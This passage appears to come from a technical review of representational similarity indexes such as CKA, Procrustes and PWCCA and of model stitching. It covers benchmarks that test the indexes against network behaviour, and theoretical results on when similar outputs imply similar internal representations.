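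Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed this with residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that indicated the class, and was barely better than chance without it. When they joined this network to an ordinary one, B, at deep layers, the combined network's predictions still agreed closely with B's, whether they fitted the connector to labels, B's outputs or B's activations.

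Their remedy changes the images used to fit the connector. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers give nearly the same activations as for x. They fit the connector on these new images, using B's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If A responds only to colour, the new image for a blue 3 may have the right colour but no recognisable digit. B then no longer responds as it would to a 3, so the connector can't learn the false match.

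With this change, agreement for the pixel network quickly fell to chance, while a network that differed only in its random start remained much more compatible. The method also revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors), which had appeared similar under standard stitching. The change doesn't help when the stitch is fitted to the true labels, because the target then doesn't depend on B's responses to the new images.

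The new images may look like noise to a person, so a low score could reflect how B treats strange inputs rather than how it treats photographs.

### What success and failure each show

A successful stitch with a trained connector shows that A's activations contain enough accessible information for B's late layers to perform the task on the tested inputs. The representations are interchangeable only in this limited sense. If a connector fitted by least squares also succeeds, B's late layers can work with an approximation of their normal activations, which is stronger evidence of interchangeability. Neither result shows that the two networks extract the same information from an image.

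Some networks can be stitched without a connector, which rules out the connector as the reason the combined network performs well. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined layers from language models before and after further training, since both versions share a design and starting weights. Every combination produced fluent text. One, with its first 8 of 32 layers from the original model and the rest from the later version, judged the authorship of textbook summaries at least as well as the original (a sensitivity of 0.59 against 0.43, where 0 is chance). The paper concludes that the early layers' weights are enough to transfer the difference between the models to another network, but that this alone doesn't show that those layers compute that difference.

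A failed stitch shows only that the search found no suitable connector. The information may be missing from A, or present in a form that a linear map can't convert. Gradient descent may also have stopped at a poor solution, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that its randomness makes scores unstable. In the table above, the shape-based network failed as a source of early layers for the ImageNet network, but Smith and colleagues attribute this partly to its low accuracy on its own task. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that large pretrained vision models could be joined reliably with appropriate training, so an early failure may be due more to the training method than to the models.

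Balogh and Jelasity still regard a connector's failure after training on the task as useful evidence of dissimilarity, because such training can use almost any way of reaching the right answer. The evidence is strongest when training fails from several starting points and the same method succeeds between networks known to be compatible. Failure of least squares alone is much weaker evidence, since Csiszárik and colleagues often restored accuracy at the same layers by training the connector on the task.

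## Benchmarks that test similarity indexes against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* treats a similarity index as a test that sorts pairs of representations into "essentially the same" and "importantly different". Ding and colleagues therefore asked for both sensitivity and specificity. An index is sensitive if it reacts to changes that alter a network's behaviour, and specific if it ignores changes that don't. Later benchmarks kept this idea but used other networks and other definitions of behaviour, and they rank the indexes differently.

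### Deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues tested specificity by comparing BERT models trained from different random initializations. CKA did well, PWCCA did badly, and Procrustes distance fell in between. Under Procrustes distance, corresponding layers of two models were closer than two layers of the same model only when those two layers were four or five layers apart.

The sensitivity test removed principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation) from BERT's last layer, which has 768 neurons, one after another, starting with the smallest. Each index was used to measure the distance between the reduced layer and the full one. An index counted as detecting the change once this distance exceeded the distance it gave between two models trained from different random starts. A linear probe trained to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews had 80% accuracy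 on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Index | Components deleted before it reacted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore reacted only when about 23 of the 768 components were left. The formulas for the two indexes explain the delay. If component i has variance λ_i, the scores between the full and the reduced layer are

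CKA = √(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ_all λ_i²) and Procrustes cosine = √(Σ_kept λ_i / Σ_all λ_i).

Suppose the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i. The 23 largest components then hold 52% of the variance. The Procrustes cosine is 0.72, but CKA is still 0.99.

The threshold differs between indexes because each measures a different distance between two training runs. PWCCA measures a large distance, which put it at a disadvantage, but it still reacted first.

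### Scoring an index by rank correlation

These two tests rely on intuition about which changes matter. To replace it with measurements, Ding and colleagues scored each index in four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as random start or depth.
2. Measure a function f for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the representation with the highest value as the reference, A.
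3. For every other representation B, compute |f(A) − f(B)| and the distance between A and B under the index.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if they put the representations in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

They chose the most accurate representation as the reference because two inaccurate ones may make different mistakes, and so be far apart despite having the same accuracy. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over layers when they tested more than one.

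| What varies | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and depth, BERT | Probe: does a passage answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and depth, BERT | Probe: film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components, BERT | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
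| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random start and depth, residual network | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Random start and depth, residual network | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Random start, residual network | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

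PWCCA is missing for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs. Procrustes never came last in the language tests, while CKA and PWCCA each led in some and trailed in others. CKA's narrow lead over Procrustes on the two image probes means little, because it disappears when the results are scored with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation.

The tests of depth are easy to pass. Probe accuracy in BERT depends mostly on depth and only weakly on the random initialization, so an index that detected only depth would score well.

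The HANS test is more demanding. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model but were fine-tuned with different random seeds. They did about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, a set of sentences on which the shortcut of looking for shared words fails. The indexes used only the copies' responses to familiar sentences, but differences in those responses gave some indication of how a copy would do on unfamiliar ones. Random seeds can therefore change what a network does, and an index that ignored all differences between seeds would miss this.

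CKA's weakness on HANS is in the last layers. At the seventh of BERT's 12 layers, its correlation was 0.66, against 0.65 for both Procrustes and PWCCA. At the last layer, CKA's correlation fell to 0.19, while Procrustes had 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57.

No index did well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, and Ding and colleagues offered these cases as a challenge for new measures. A limitation of their scoring is that f is a single accuracy, so two networks that are equally accurate but err on different inputs count as functionally identical.

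### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, covers 24 similarity measures and 14 network designs: four graph networks, three language models and seven image classifiers. The networks were trained on seven datasets. ReSi compares their final hidden layers and sets the ground truth in two ways.

Grounding by prediction uses ten networks that differ only in their training seeds. Each of the 45 pairs gets two measurements, the similarity of the networks' representations and a difference in their predictions, and the score is the rank correlation between the two. One test uses the difference in accuracy. A second test uses the difference in individual outputs, which Ding and colleagues did not compare. It measures this difference either by how often the predicted labels differ or by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities given to every class.

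In grounding by design, the researchers create differences through training and check whether an index detects them. There are four such tests:

- **Label randomisation:** groups of networks learn from labels that are correct, partly random or fully random.
- **Shortcut affinity:** the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups than for others.
- **Augmentation:** groups train on inputs altered to different degrees.
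- **Layer monotonicity:** within one network, layers should become less similar the further apart they are.

The first three require two networks from the same group to be more similar than two from different groups. Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every within-group pair ranks above every between-group pair. With two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs are within a group, so random similarity values would score about 0.44.

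The next table shows the leading measures for one network per domain, with CKA's score in brackets. Several are less well known. Distance correlation applies CKA's formula to plain distances between inputs instead of squared ones. Rank similarity, Jaccard similarity and second-order cosine similarity all compare each input's nearest neighbours. Soft correlation match pairs up neurons, and RTD compares the topology of the two sets of points.

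| Test | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (language) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Distance correlation, 0.42 (0.27) | Difference in how evenly points spread, 0.35 (−0.06) | CKA, 0.36 |
| Output difference | Procrustes and RSA, 0.63 (0.58) | Rank similarity, 0.56 (0.48) | Soft correlation match, 0.45 (0.30) |
| Label randomisation | Difference in Gram matrix norms, 0.92 (0.66) | Cosine after the best rotation, 0.99 (0.59) | Ten measures including CKA, 1.00 |
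| Shortcut affinity | Twelve measures including CKA, 1.00 | Three neighbour measures, 0.64 (0.38) | Twelve measures including CKA, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | RTD, 1.00 (0.75) | Distance correlation, 0.62 (0.61) | RSA, 0.98 (0.90) |
| Layer monotonicity | Five measures including PWCCA, 1.00 (0.89) | PWCCA, 1.00 (0.96) | Distance correlation, RSA and RTD, 0.97 (0.87) |

No measure ranked first on every test or in all three domains. Across all tests, networks and datasets, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images and second-order cosine similarity for graphs. Distance correlation was the most consistently good, with the second- or third-best median rank in every domain.

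Small choices in preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. On label randomisation with BERT, the version without scaling scored 0.86 and the version with scaling scored 0.49. For GraphSAGE's outputs the order reversed, with correlations of −0.18 without scaling and 0.63 with it.

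The correlations with predictions are also less certain than they would be with 45 independent pairs, because the pairs come from only ten networks, so one unusual network affects nine pairs.

### Readouts on altered images

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight similarity indexes on 19 vision models. The models included convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet, and untrained versions of four designs. The 20 datasets were mostly altered ImageNet pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and objects with the texture of something else. Three were for new tasks: recognising textures, flowers and faces.

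For each dataset, Bo and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the layer before each model's output and recorded its decisions on held-out images. "Behaviour" in this study therefore means the readout's decisions rather than the network's own outputs. Each of nine measures compared two models' readouts by their class probabilities, by which classes they confused, or by which images they classified correctly. This gave a table of behavioural similarities between all the models, which Bo and colleagues correlated with the corresponding table for each index.

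| Index | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The untrained models may account for much of this ranking. Bo and colleagues measured how well each index separated groups of models using d′, the difference between average within-group and between-group similarity, divided by the typical spread. For trained against untrained models, Procrustes had a d′ of 3.73, while CCA had 0.57 and linear regression 0.55. The three indexes that agreed best with behaviour also separated trained from untrained models best. All the behavioural measures separated these two groups too, with a d′ of at least 1.68. An index that only distinguished trained from untrained networks would therefore also correlate with behaviour. Bo and colleagues report no separate correlations for the trained models, the ones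 most researchers want to compare.

CCA also had little chance of doing well. Most of the layers had 2,048 or more neurons, and most of the datasets had no more than 1,280 images. With so few images, nearly all the canonical correlations are 1 for any pair of such layers. CCA's low score therefore results from the sample size and is little evidence of whether CCA tracks behaviour when there are enough inputs.

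The choice of the layer before the output seems to have mattered less. The tables of similarities for layers 60% to 80% of the way through the models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the tables for that layer.

### Newer benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a model's family, rather than its behaviour, as the ground truth. They took 35 trained vision models from six families, defined by design and by whether training used labels, and measured how well four indexes, not including CKA, separated the families. RSA had the highest d′ (3.95), followed by soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). The last three all fit one representation to the other, and those with stricter limits on the map separated the families better.

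A high score on this test may be a drawback for someone interested in function. Bo and colleagues found that behaviour hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of at most 0.61. An index that clearly separates the two is probably measuring architectural differences that have little effect on a readout's decisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on intuition and that models from different families may have converged.

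Ding and colleagues' challenge has also drawn a response. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, proposed a version of CKA, called AD-CKA, that compares several layers of each network at once. They turn each layer's centered Gram matrix C into a table of transition probabilities between inputs, as in a random walk:

P = J + αC, where J = (1/n)11ᵀ

and α is small enough to keep every entry from being negative. They then multiply the tables of the chosen layers. Because the rows and columns of C sum to zero, JC and CJ are both zero, and the product for two layers is

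P₂P₁ = J + α₂α₁C₂C₁.

Centering removes J, so AD-CKA amounts to applying CKA's formula to the product of the layers' centered Gram matrices.

On the antonym test, AD-CKA raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41, and on the test with numbers it raised it from 0.12 to 0.20. On ReSi's accuracy test, it scored 0.43 for BERT, where ordinary CKA scored −0.06. The gain did not extend to residual networks; for ResNet18, AD-CKA scored 0.17 and ordinary CKA scored 0.36.

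These comparisons may overstate how well the new measure works, because the best choice of layers differed between tests. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers for individual outputs. A researcher with a new question would not know in advance which layers to use.

Khandait and Gerken also tried a simpler version, which raises a single layer's table to a power t. By the same algebra, this replaces each eigenvalue λ of the centered Gram matrix with λᵗ, so with a linear kernel it gives the directions of greatest variance more weight than CKA does. The simpler version improved the accuracy correlation for ResNet18 only from 0.36 to 0.38.

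### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What counts as function | Linear CKA | Procrustes | CCA variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Accuracy of probes, and of networks on unfamiliar inputs | Best for depth, worst for deleted components and HANS | Never last in language tests | PWCCA best for deleted components and HANS, worst for depth |
| ReSi | Predictions, or known differences in training | 1st for language, 8th for images, 11th for graphs | 7th, 6th and 10th | PWCCA 17th, 16th and 22nd |
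| Bo and colleagues | Decisions of linear readouts | 2nd of eight | 1st of eight | Mean CCA far behind |
| Wu and colleagues | Model family (not a function) | Not tested | 3rd of four | Not tested |

CKA does well when a change affects a layer's overall geometry, as depth and training do, but badly when the change lies in low-variance directions, as in the deletion test. Procrustes gives those directions more weight, so it is more sensitive than CKA to such changes, though less sensitive than PWCCA to random initialization.

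The benchmarks disagree most about PWCCA, which was the best index on HANS but had a correlation of −0.33 with accuracy differences between BERT models in ReSi. Sample size probably explains part of this. The film-review data that ReSi used for this test have only 872 validation sentences, and BERT's layers have 768 neurons. At least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore 1 for any two models, leaving at most 103 that can reflect real differences.

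The tests also used different networks. The models in the HANS test were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model, so even small differences between them arose during fine-tuning. ReSi's BERT models were each pretrained separately, which probably introduced many differences in low-variance directions that were unrelated to accuracy.

A researcher choosing an index should look for the benchmark closest to their own question. Someone comparing fine-tuned copies of one model, for example, can learn more from the HANS test than from an average rank over image classifiers and graph networks.

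### Should similar outputs mean similar inner layers?

Except in Wu and colleagues' study, an index mostly scores well on these benchmarks by giving higher similarity to networks that behave more alike. This partly assumes that networks with different behaviour should have different representations. That assumption is reasonable when behaviour means the decisions of readouts fitted in the same way, because identical representations then give identical readouts. It is weaker when behaviour means the network's own outputs, since the difference may lie entirely in the output weights. Klabunde and colleagues accept this limitation of grounding by prediction.

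The other expectation, that networks with the same behaviour should have the same representations, is more doubtful. The best theoretical support for it comes from a result reviewed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Many classifiers and language models give label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden layer's response to input x, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for y. For any two labels y and y₀,

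log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two networks give the same probabilities for every label and input, these dot products must also be the same. With enough labels, one can then solve for f(x), which is a fixed invertible linear map of the other network's response. The proof requires more labels than the layer has neurons. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a few thousand neurons can meet this condition, but a ten-class classifier with 512 neurons can't.

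Even when it applies, the result guarantees a perfect score only for indexes that allow any invertible linear map between the two layers, such as CCA and linear regression. The map may stretch some directions more than others, so linear CKA can be well below 1 for two networks with identical outputs.

The guarantee also fails when the outputs are only nearly identical. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the output vectors for several classes point in different directions around a circle, and each class's activations lie close to its own vector. A second network arranges the classes in a different order, so that cats are next to trucks instead of dogs. As the output vectors get longer, both networks become almost certain of the right label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) tends to zero. The arrangements stay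 as different as before, and there may be no linear map between them. Similarly, the paper reports that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 had dissimilar representations although they performed about equally well.

The two arrangements differ in the tiny probabilities they give to the wrong labels. A distance that compares the logarithms of all the probabilities detects this difference, and the paper proves that two networks close under that distance must have similar representations. Several of the benchmarks rely on accuracy and predicted labels, which discard the probabilities of the wrong labels.

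Braun and colleagues provide further evidence against the assumption. They moved the weights of two-layer linear networks at random among solutions that fit the training data perfectly. For solutions with few restrictions on their weights, the correlation between two networks' Gram matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. How well a linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended more on the kind of solution than on the function.

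Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs forces such networks to adopt a geometry that reflects the task. Their proof that robustness to noise in the weights does so rests on two sources of error. Let H be the hidden activations, with one row per input, and W the output weights. Random noise in W is multiplied by H, so it adds an error proportional to ‖H‖². Noise in the earlier weights passes through W and adds an error proportional to ‖W‖². With suitably scaled noise, the most robust network minimises

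‖H‖² + ‖W‖²

while keeping its outputs, HW, fixed. Braun and colleagues' solution to this problem implies that the Gram matrix of the hidden layer is the matrix square root of the Gram matrix of the outputs. If the outputs' Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 100 and 4, for instance, the hidden layer's has 10 and 2. Two such networks with the same outputs therefore have a linear CKA of 1, provided their activations are centered in the same way.

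Ordinary training often favours small weights, so it may push networks towards such solutions. Braun and colleagues found related effects in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. Adding redundant neurons or rescaling existing ones left the outputs unchanged, but made accuracy fall faster as noise in the weights increased.

The benchmarks also suggest that behaviour and geometry are related in trained networks. For example, the correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 on HANS came from networks that nobody had altered to make the two agree. But correlations of that size leave many exceptions. Bo and colleagues note that large networks can produce similar outputs through different internal processes, so an index can disagree with behaviour without being wrong.

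A low benchmark score is hard to interpret, even when training fixes the ground truth. In ReSi's label randomisation test, a measure scores well if it rates networks trained on random labels as more similar to each other than to networks trained on correct ones. Morcos and colleagues had found, using PWCCA, that two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising network and a generalising one. In ReSi's test with ResNet18, PWCCA scored 0.81 while CKA and nine other measures scored 1.00, so by those ten measures the memorising networks did resemble each other more. PWCCA may have missed a real resemblance, or the other measures may have picked up something incidental, such as how the variance is spread. The test's scoring assumes the first explanation.
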